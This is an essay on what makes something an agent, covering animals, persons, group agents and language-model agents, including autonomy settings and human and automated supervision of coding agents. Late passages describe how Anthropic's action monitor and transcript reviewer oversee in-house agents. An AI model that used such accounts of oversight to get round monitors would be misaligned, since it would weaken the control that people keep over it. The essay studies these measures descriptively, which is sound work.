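The jays could also have been following a simple rule to store each food wherever it had been scarce. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) tested this rule against real planning in a setup where the two would produce different patterns of storage. Its Eurasian jays followed neither pattern and spread their food roughly evenly. They are a different species from the jays in the earlier study, so this doesn't overturn that result, but nobody has yet established how either species decides where to store food.

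Some of the jays' storing behaviour is clearly built in, since they will store stones when they have nothing suitable. But Clayton, Emery and Dickinson also report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that jays search less for food that has lost its value to them, and store less of a food if they keep finding it spoiled or stolen. Like the lightly trained rats, they seem to take account of the results of their actions, though how far ahead they look is less certain.

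### Davidson's dog

The rats and jays seem to have something like beliefs, but Davidson thought that no creature without language has any. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak.

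Davidson asks what exactly a dog believes when it seems to think that a cat is in an oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, but we couldn't tell from anything the dog does which of these it believes. To think of the oak as a tree at all, the dog would also need many other beliefs about trees.

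His main argument is that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, because it must understand that it could be wrong. If you think there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you are surprised because you realise you believed something false. He argues that this understanding comes only from language, through comparing one's own view of a thing with another speaker's. On this argument a dog has no beliefs, so on the standard view it does not act in the full sense.

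The first step is the weaker one because the dog could correct its mistake by thinking about the cat, without thinking about its own beliefs. If it spots the cat in the maple, it will run over and bark there.

Dretske attributed beliefs to animals because they learn. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he describes a bird that gets sick from eating a poisonous monarch butterfly and then avoids viceroys too, which look like monarchs but which he assumes are good to eat. Viceroys have done the bird no harm, so it avoids them because of what it takes them to be.

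Tyler Burge does not think an agent needs beliefs. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he argues that agency begins before perception and thought, where a whole organism does something in a coordinated way that serves its needs. A single-celled paramecium does this when it swims by beating its cilia, the tiny hairs on its surface.

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward holds that many animals are agents because they settle what their bodies will do. This is close to van Lier's notion of an agent. Steward thinks there would be no action in a deterministic world, because nobody can settle a matter unless it is still open. On her view, a pigeon choosing between two crumbs is an agent, but a chess program whose software fixes every move is not. Misselhorn allows agents in a deterministic world, so she cannot accept Steward's reason for counting the pigeon as an agent.

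Ralf Stoecker, whose position is nearer to Davidson's, argues that only human beings act in the strict sense, because only they can account for their reasons to others. In *Können nichtmenschliche Tiere handeln?* (Can non-human animals act?), Keil asks why giving an account should be what turns behaviour into action. Someone who waters a neighbour's plants and never mentions it has still acted. Keil also asks why there should be exactly two senses of "act", one strict and one loose, when the ability to act could be a matter of degree.

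Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. *Why people are atypical agents* instead takes insects as the standard case and counts people as agents only by extension, as we do countries and companies.

### Apes and beliefs about beliefs

Tomasello ranks agents in a similar way to Misselhorn. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he attributes goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals and rational agency to early apes. His last stage is early humans' ability to act together with others, which is not on Misselhorn's list.

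Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published evidence in 2001 that apes keep track of what they know. They hid food in one of several tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that had not seen which tube it was in were more likely to bend down and look before choosing. The apes may have looked because they knew they didn't know where the food was, though an animal could also search whenever it hesitates.

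Apes may also have beliefs about someone else's beliefs. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a man saw where someone in a gorilla suit had hidden an object. While the man was away, the "gorilla" removed it. When he came back, the apes tended to look first at the place where he wrongly thought it was. The apes might have been relying on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, but if they weren't, they have reached Misselhorn's third level.

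### What makes a person

Frankfurt's account of the top level comes from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Many animals want things, but Frankfurt thought that only human beings seem able to want to have, or not to have, certain desires. He called these second-order desires. He considered one kind, the second-order volition, essential to being a person. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act.

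Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on, and put all animals and very young children in this class. An addict who craves a drug and doesn't care whether they act on the craving is a wanton. An unwilling addict has the same craving but also wants to stay off the drug, and wants to act on that second desire. This last want is a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition if the doctor wants to feel the craving in order to understand the patients, without wanting to take the drug.

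Frankfurt's wanton addict can be highly intelligent and reason well about how to get the drug, so being a person takes more than intelligence. The further step concerns whether people are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. This is closer to Darwall's personal autonomy than to freedom from a human operator.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants any more than the craving does. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too. Frankfurt's answer was that people can commit themselves to a desire so decisively that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary and suggested that what matters is what people value, which need not involve higher-order desires.

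Dennett's "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) gives six conditions:

- The being is rational.
- We can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
- Others treat it in a certain way.
- It can treat others in the same way.
- It can communicate in language.
- It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett connects with self-consciousness.

The first three of Dennett's conditions of personhood depend on one another, and a chess computer can meet them if we take the intentional stance towards it. The fourth requires beliefs about beliefs. Dennett discusses a dog that wanted its owner's chair. Whimpering didn't work, so it scratched at the front door. When the owner got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. The dog may have intended its owner to believe that it wanted to go out, or it may only have learned that scratching gets people out of chairs.

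Language requires still more, because speakers normally intend their listeners to recognise what they intend. For Dennett, self-consciousness involves taking the same attitude to oneself, by asking oneself for reasons and trying to change one's own mind. This is how he accommodates Frankfurt's second-order volitions. He did not think the six conditions were sufficient for being a person. He saw being a person as an ideal that human beings only approach, and thought any threshold would be arbitrary, which fits a gradual view.

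### Infants and people who cannot move

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, distinguish a child's agency from an adult's when they compare robots with human beings. Infants are low on both scales, since adults carry them about and they can't yet reflect on their reasons. Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson adapted the devaluation test for small children in 2008. The children touched pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips, and the experimenters then showed them one clip until they were bored with it. Children aged around three or four then touched the picture for that clip less often, but those aged around two or under did not.

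On this test, a rat with a little training does better than a toddler who is already learning to talk. The test measures only one ability, and small children find it hard to hold back a practised movement, so the result does not show that the rat is the more intelligent agent. A low score also does not mean that a child matters less.

People who cannot move raise a different problem for the scales. In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, with locked-in syndrome, able to move little except his left eyelid. He composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking at each letter he wanted as an assistant repeatedly read out the alphabet.

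Dung treats people with locked-in syndrome as agents who score highly on every dimension except efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Misselhorn's scheme has no such dimension. Bauby is clearly at the top of her scale of intelligence, but his place on the scale of autonomy depends on how we read her definition. Read literally, it gives him less autonomy than a robotic vacuum cleaner, because he couldn't produce a sentence without outside intervention. But his assistant didn't choose the words. If autonomy is about who controls what an agent does, as it was for the robot whose owner empties the dust container, Bauby had a lot of autonomy whenever someone was there to read him the alphabet.

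## Groups as agents

Misselhorn counts groups such as publishing companies as agents. A publishing company buys the rights to a book, and if it doesn't pay, the author sues the company, not the editor who signed the letter. Bauby and his assistant also produced a book together, but nobody would say they formed a third agent who wrote it. We therefore need to know what a company has that two people working together lack.

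### Flocks, crowds and duets

A flock of starlings can turn in the air as if somebody were directing it. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, got the same effect from simulated birds, which he called boids. Each boid follows three rules, and the earlier rules take priority over the later ones:

- Avoid bumping into nearby boids.
- Match their speed and direction.
- Stay close to them.

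No boid in Reynolds's simulation has information about where the flock is heading. When one swerves to avoid a pillar, its neighbours swerve to stay with it, then their neighbours do the same, and the turn spreads through the flock. Reynolds thought real flocks and schools work in much the same way. Herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long, and a fish can't keep track of millions of others.

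A flock that splits to pass a pillar and then closes up again returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, which is part of what Dung requires for having a goal. But the three rules already explain this, so supposing that the flock wants to stay together adds little. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) are less ready to rule out flocks as agents. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, they use a model of flocking to explore how simple agents could jointly have agency and knowledge that none of them has alone.

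People can also look coordinated without acting together. In an example from Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them would have run there even if the others hadn't. But dancers who made exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor performance would be acting together. For Searle, this is because each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this", which can't be reduced to intentions about what "I" am doing.

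His argument against breaking it down, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, uses the example of a class of business graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each sets out to get rich, believes that selfishness is the way to do one's part for humanity, and knows that the others believe this too. They all intend to do their part in the same project, but they aren't cooperating.

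Michael Bratman thinks ordinary individual intentions are enough for a shared intention if they fit together in the right way. Suppose two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't share an intention unless each also intends to make their plans compatible. The business graduates fail this condition, because none of them means to fit their career around anyone else's. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) is about small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and does not include an orchestra with a conductor.

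Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on what the participants owe each other. Two people who go for a walk together have each shown that they are ready to commit jointly, and on her view neither can call the walk off alone. If one turns down a side street without a word, the other can complain. Gilbert also holds that a joint commitment creates a "plural subject" distinct from the individuals, which would make even two walkers a collective subject of some kind.

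Most theories of group agency require more than a shared intention, because a shared intention and an organised body can each exist without the other. The Stanford entry gives the example of a physics student funded through the American government's effort to win the space race, who helps the United States pursue that aim while caring only about a career and a mortgage. Conversely, striking workers may fully share an aim, but List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says the individual workers are still the agents. The union that called the strike is a better candidate for a group agent.

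### List and Pettit's conditions

Christian List developed his theory of group agency with Philip Pettit. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) begins with a small robot on a table covered with cylinders. When a cylinder falls over, the robot rolls up to it and stands it upright. The robot meets their three conditions for being an agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, such as a record of which cylinders have fallen.
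- It has motivational states, which specify how things should be. Here the cylinders should be upright.
- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

A court can meet the same conditions. Its findings represent what happened between the two sides, its task is to apply the law, and it acts by issuing an order. But these findings may belong to the judges rather than to the court.

A group doesn't automatically believe what all or most of its members believe, although that is the simplest view of group belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes Gilbert's counterexample of a philosophy department whose members all think that eating meat is immoral but are afraid to say so. It would be odd to call this the department's view when nobody has ever mentioned it at work. The discursive dilemma shows that a group may also have to accept something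 that most of its members reject.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, he owes damages only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | He broke it (q) | He owes damages (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
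| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court followed the majority on every question, it would have to tell the customer that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it and that the builder owes nothing.

The judges could vote only on whether the contract was valid and whether the builder broke it, and let the conclusion follow. The builder would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. The judges could instead vote only on whether he owes damages. He would then keep his money, but to explain why, the court would have to deny that the contract was valid or that he broke it, and two of the three judges accept each of these claims. The court could also adopt all of Judge A's views, which would be consistent, but it would then no longer have a view of its own.

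More elaborate voting rules don't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of votes, treat the members equally, decide every proposition by the same rule using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements. A group that wants consistent views on connected propositions has to give up one of these, and it usually gives up deciding each proposition separately.

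With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand is growing, the site is safe and the bank will lend the money. Each of its three directors doubts a different premise. Every premise passes two votes to one, so the company builds the factory, though all three directors would have voted against it.

As List explains, the members' views still determine what the group thinks, but not question by question. To find out whether the company favours the factory, we need to know what the directors think about the premises and how the company combines their votes, not just whether the directors favour it themselves.

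This makes the group partly independent of its members. If the directors notice that none of them wants the factory, they can scrap the procedure and cancel the plan, so the company's judgement can differ from theirs only while they are willing to follow the rules. People often do follow them, because a court or company that abandoned its rules whenever the result was unwelcome would soon lose the trust of the people who deal with it.

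### French, Velasquez and "as-if" intentions

Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are agents because of how they make decisions. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), French pointed to a chart of who holds which position and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. Together they turn what individuals do into something the corporation does. For example, when three directors raise their hands at a board meeting, the rules may count this as the company's decision to buy a competitor, though the same gesture in a restaurant may only be a coffee order.

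Manuel Velasquez objected in 1983 that a corporation's actions always begin with its members. The corporation may shape their intentions, but it only carries them out. In 2003 he distinguished intrinsic from "as-if" intentionality. People have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes are literally in their conscious minds. When we say that a company intends something, we are either drawing an analogy with people or, as in law, deciding to treat the company as if it had a mind.

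The factory is a difficult case for Velasquez's first objection, because none of the directors intended to build it. He could reply that each of them intended to abide by the vote, so the decision still came from their intentions. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the company is building a factory. To explain that, we have to describe the company's procedure and its result.

List answers the objection that groups have only "as-if" intentions by pointing to social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the economists' picture of a rational agent better than any human does. List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as we believe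 in electromagnetic fields because physicists need them in their explanations.

This argument depends on whether the explanations are indispensable. With enough time, a historian might explain everything a firm did by following each manager from meeting to meeting, but this history would still have to include the rules that turned the managers' votes into the firm's decisions. Unlike Dennett, List treats being explicable as an agent as evidence that the three conditions hold, not as the same thing as being an agent.

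Velasquez can still insist that a real intention has to be in a conscious mind, but this would rule out the chess program as well as the company. Misselhorn allows that a machine's states can play the role of beliefs and desires without consciousness, so she can't deny that a company's states can do the same just because the company isn't conscious.

Enactivists, who deny that a vacuum robot is an agent, are more willing to count groups as agents. Tomczyk argues that some groups can meet the three enactivist conditions even though the groups themselves aren't alive, because their living members keep them going. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* proposes a similar test, in which the activities that make up a group agent must produce and sustain the group, and the group will run down or fail if any of them stops. Stapleton and Froese (2015) add that in a genuinely collective agent, the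 parts must be agents as well as the whole.

### Where groups belong on the two scales

The discursive dilemma shows that a group can have a view distinct from its members' views, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone outside controls what the group does. Misselhorn's scale of autonomy measures freedom from that outside control, not independence from the members, who are part of the group. A subsidiary whose parent company approves every purchase has little autonomy, even if its board reaches conclusions that no director holds. An independent shop has a lot, even if its owners agree about everything.

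The intelligence scale needs similar care, because a crowd can solve a problem without being an agent. In 1906 almost 800 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight, but the visitors had no common aim and did not act together on the answer. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also distinguish collective intelligence from collective agency.

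A group agent's intelligence depends on how well it gets information to where it makes decisions. If a firm's engineers know a product will overheat while its sales staff promise delivery next month, the firm is behaving stupidly, however clever its employees are. A group can also reach the upper part of the scale, where an agent reflects on its own reasons. A supreme court does this when it overrules one of its old judgements after examining the reasoning in it.

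Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a group behaves like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's benefit is:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's. The number a sets how much the citizen gains from pollution (through cheaper goods, for example), b sets how quickly the gains tail off, and d sets the harm from the world total. The researchers made pollution less attractive to the citizens by different amounts, as a tax might, and worked out how each country's pollution would change. They then tried to predict these changes by treating each country as one agent with a formula of the same form.

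Under two of the three voting systems tested, treating countries as agents predicted pollution better than assuming it would stay the same. With median voting, where the middle vote wins, it cut the prediction error by 88.6%. The second system pays citizens in a way that encourages honesty and picks the level with the greatest total benefit. There the error fell by 95%, but the mathematics guarantees a good fit, because adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same shape. In the third system, a lottery picks one citizen in each country to decide, and the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

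A country that picks its dictator by lottery may pursue clean air one day and heavy industry the next, so it makes sense that it scores badly as a single agent. But the test also penalises unpredictability, and no model could have predicted who would win the lottery. A chess program can be an agent even when nobody can predict its moves, so the good result for median voting is more informative than the bad one for the lottery.

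### List's comparison with AI

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. On his view, agency can exist in at least three kinds of "hardware": biological, electronic and social. A company and a robot both combine information from many sources, revise their view of the world as it changes, and must stay reasonably consistent as a whole. The vote on the factory is then like a small program whose components are the directors.

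Groups and AI systems differ in how people are related to them. A company consists of its members and can't do anything unless some of them act. An AI system's designers create it but aren't parts of it, and it can keep working without them. List concludes that AI systems could become even more autonomous than groups.

This difference also limits how far the discursive dilemma applies to machines. List and Pettit needed their proof because the members' views determine the group's view, so the group's view could seem to be nothing more than theirs. The views of Deep Blue's engineers did not determine its assessment of a position in the same way, so the case for treating a machine as a separate agent has to come from how the machine itself works. List suggests that some systems with limited abilities are better described as advanced tools than as agents. His examples of limited systems include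 a robotic floor cleaner, which Misselhorn uses as a minimal case of autonomy.

### Teams of AI agents

Like a company, and unlike a single machine, a team of AI agents is made up of members. Developers build such teams by giving several language-model agents different parts of a task and letting them exchange messages, as *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), each agent had its own queue of tasks and messages, and an idle agent resumed work when a new one arrived. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised teams, in which one agent plans for all the others, from decentralised teams of equals and from mixtures of the two.

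The largest well-documented case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents running at the same time proved that it could, about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three an hour for each of 10,000 agents.

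These messages are a reason to consider the group an agent, because they let the programs divide up the work and build on each other's results, as people in a research institute do. If 10,000 programs had each tried the problem alone and one had succeeded, it would have been more like OpenAI buying 10,000 lottery tickets.

But OpenAI's staff did much of what an institute's directors would do. They chose the problem and told separate groups to try to prove or disprove that the flow always stays smooth. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them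 on, including to the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

How the team settled disagreements matters more than who supplied its goal, since a court also decides cases it didn't choose. A group agent needs some way to reach one view and act on it. Suppose half the agents thought an approach was hopeless and the other half wanted to continue. A mathematical proof can settle whether a step is correct, whatever the majority thinks, but not which unfinished approach deserves another day's work. OpenAI does not describe any procedure by which the 10,000 agents made such choices as a group, and its staff made at least some of them.

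Experiments on groups of language-model agents, which Jørgensen and colleagues suggest as a use for their framework, could provide better evidence. For example, if a team were searching for a proof, researchers could show a few members that a popular approach is bound to fail and watch whether the whole team abandons it and redivides the remaining work. If treating the team as a single agent seeking the proof predicted these changes well, that would be evidence of collective agency. Treating a group as an agent could also reveal an aim that no member has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a learning system with an actor that tries to please a critic and a critic that tries to predict rewards. Together they behave as if they were trying to maximise the reward, though neither has that aim.

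The team could also have been both a tool and an agent, just as a law firm is an agent even though clients use it to win cases. OpenAI's published material shows that the team was extremely capable at mathematics, but not that it had its own view about what to do next. The larger group of OpenAI's researchers and their AI agents is more clearly a group agent, with the researchers setting the direction and the AI agents doing the mathematics.

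## AI agents built on language models

The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team ran on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model by itself only continues a text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of an untrained model that might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple". The training procedure compares this with the actual next word, "chess", and slightly adjusts the network's billions of parameters to make "chess" more likely. After a vast number of such corrections, further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

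The trained model produces its answer piece by piece, processing the whole text so far before it adds each piece. Answering doesn't change the network, so the only record of a conversation is the text itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

### The agent loop

Suppose you want to see a film on Friday evening. An early version of ChatGPT could at most suggest one. An agent built on a language model can buy the ticket, to take an example from Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026. It can do this because an ordinary computer program surrounds the model and runs a loop:

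1. The program gives the model your request, some notes on your tastes and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a payment service.
2. The model writes a plan and then a command, for example to look up Friday's showings.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and writes the next command. If the first film has sold out, it looks for another.
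5. The loop ends when the model reports that it has bought the ticket, or when you or the program stop it.

The model still produces only text, but each command changes what it receives next. Franklin and Graesser required this of an agent when they excluded the payroll program.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that developers use to turn chatbots into agents: longer memory, planning, checking their own output, tools, and other agents to work with. The longer memory can include notes on a user's tastes, which serve the same purpose as the photographs Leonard Shelby relies on in the film *Memento* because he can't form new memories. Developers now build some of the planning and checking into the model by training it to write out its reasoning before it answers.

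The loop also fits Floridi and Sanders's formula for how a system changes state. The state is the text so far, the rule f is the model, and the input is whatever the tools return. The model can keep writing without new input, so the agent is autonomous in their sense. Whether it is adaptable depends on what we count as its state, as it did for Menace, the matchbox machine. If the agent notes down that you hate horror films, it will choose differently next week, and from outside it seems to have changed its rule. Someone who reads the notes will see that the model is the same and only its text has grown.

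### Ability and permission

You could set a film-buying agent to suggest three films and wait for your choice, fill the basket and ask before paying, or pay without asking. The model is equally good at finding films in all three cases, but the agent has the least autonomy in the first and the most in the last. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, a better model makes the agent more self-sufficient, while your settings determine how self-directed it is.

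In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give AI agents, using data from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

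These two findings fit together if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual. They are like Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast but is ready to brake. An agent supervised this way has more autonomy than one that must ask before each step, but less than one that runs while its user sleeps.

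The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released better models, which suggests that it came more from growing trust than from growing ability.

The research organisation METR found that a Claude model could do tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's warning against comparing this figure directly with how long the model runs, because METR's figure measures how hard the tasks are. METR also tested the model without interruptions or real consequences. Still, Anthropic concluded in *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle.

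By default, Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users had approved 97% of these requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The change gave more autonomy to every agent whose user kept the default, without making the underlying model more intelligent. Where users had been approving requests without reading them, the agent gained less autonomy than it might seem, because those users had rarely used their power to refuse.

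A supervisor can also be a machine. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks what its in-house agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Misselhorn's definition of autonomy mentions only control by humans, but a monitor that can stop an agent limits its autonomy as much as a person who can stop it. A second system reviews finished work, so it doesn't reduce an agent's autonomy while the agent is working. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most urgent.

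### Four dimensions and three profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, mainly to help regulators. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its levels follow those for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals the agent has to find, put in order and balance. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. None of the four requires the agent to have beliefs like a person's.

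| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task by itself | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects through people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex series of steps | Related tasks, such as board games |
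| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person for critical decisions | Small physical effects, larger ones through people, or control of a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued directly | Several different fields |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or extensive control through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human mental tasks |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Extensive control of the physical world | Sets its own goals without limit | All human mental tasks |

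Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent's efficacy rises one level when it moves from a simulation to an environment where people carry out its suggestions, and another level when it moves from there to the physical world.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 (a chat assistant from 2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) with tools such as control of a web browser. A chess engine would share AlphaGo's profile. Claude's scores of 3, 3, 4 and 3 also fit a coding agent that works without asking for approval. If the same agent has to ask before each action, its user must stay engaged, so its autonomy drops to level 2.

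| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chat assistant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent that asks before each action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Coding agent that works without asking | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The chess engine scores higher for autonomy than the chat assistant because it plays a whole game by itself, while someone has to start each exchange with the assistant and check the answer. But the engine scores lower for goal complexity because its only goal is to win, even though beating a grandmaster is much harder than most of what people asked ChatGPT-3.5 to do. Goal complexity doesn't measure skill, so a weak chess program could get the same score as a strong one.

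A coding agent also fits awkwardly into the levels of efficacy. It can delete a company's customer records without anyone carrying out its suggestion, but it doesn't touch a physical object. The robotic vacuum cleaner's rating is odd too. Its small physical effects put it at level 3, above a chat assistant that advises millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their ratings heuristics and expect others to adjust the weights. They also point out that an agent's efficacy rises sharply when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

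They stress that a profile belongs to a model in a particular setting. The same model has one profile when it can only talk and another once developers give it tools, a memory and permission to use a company's computers.

### What agents did unaided in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished research tasks from the company's staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The type of work mattered even more. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished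 models.

Part of the rise may come from the researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. The figures also depend on both intelligence and autonomy, because an agent gets credit only if it was able to do the task and nobody intervened. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over an earlier six-month period, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

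Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates the work of its model Claude on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90%. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The Rundown AI describes one case in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. This is very close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, where a person makes the critical decision. The exact percentage should be treated with caution because the ratings came partly from Claude models.

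The two companies counted different things, so their figures don't show whose agents are more autonomous. OpenAI's report does show that its researchers now spread their supervision thinly. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of about 46 hours a day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). At the busiest point of the day, more than two thirds of the researchers had an average of at least four agents running at once. Nobody can follow four agents step by step, so each is freer from intervention than a single agent would be under the same rules.

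### Peak or floor?

An agent's intelligence could be judged by the best it can do or by what it does every time, and a success rate of 46% doesn't separate the two. Suppose one agent completes the same 46 tasks out of 100 whenever it tries, while another has a 46% chance at every task. The second can sometimes complete tasks that the first never does, but the first never fails at its 46. Citing work by Burnell and colleagues, Barandiaran and Almendros warn that overall scores can hide "pockets of unpredictable failure" and make a model seem more reliable than it is.

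Measures of long tasks can also hide how often agents fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) rates agents by the length of the tasks they complete half of the time, and reports that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the agents had to succeed nine times out of ten, the tasks would be shorter.

Small errors matter more to an agent than to a chatbot, because there may be nobody to catch them. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a cake recipe that an agent designs and carries out with 98% accuracy, and that still ends with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance that a recipe of 34 steps goes right throughout is:

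0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50

The agent loop improves these odds when the results of one step reveal a mistake in an earlier one. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, see it crash and repair it. The loop helps less with baking a cake, where mistakes don't show until someone tastes it.

People's best and worst performances can also be far apart. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. We judge his intelligence at chess mainly by how well he usually plays, so one blunder doesn't change that judgment much. The failures of OpenAI's agents look less like occasional blunders, since they were much more common in some types of work than in others. This fits Misselhorn's idea that there are different types of intelligence. An agent can be good at spotting trouble in a training run and poor at writing the code that runs finished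 models, and neither its best nor its worst performance would describe its ability at both.

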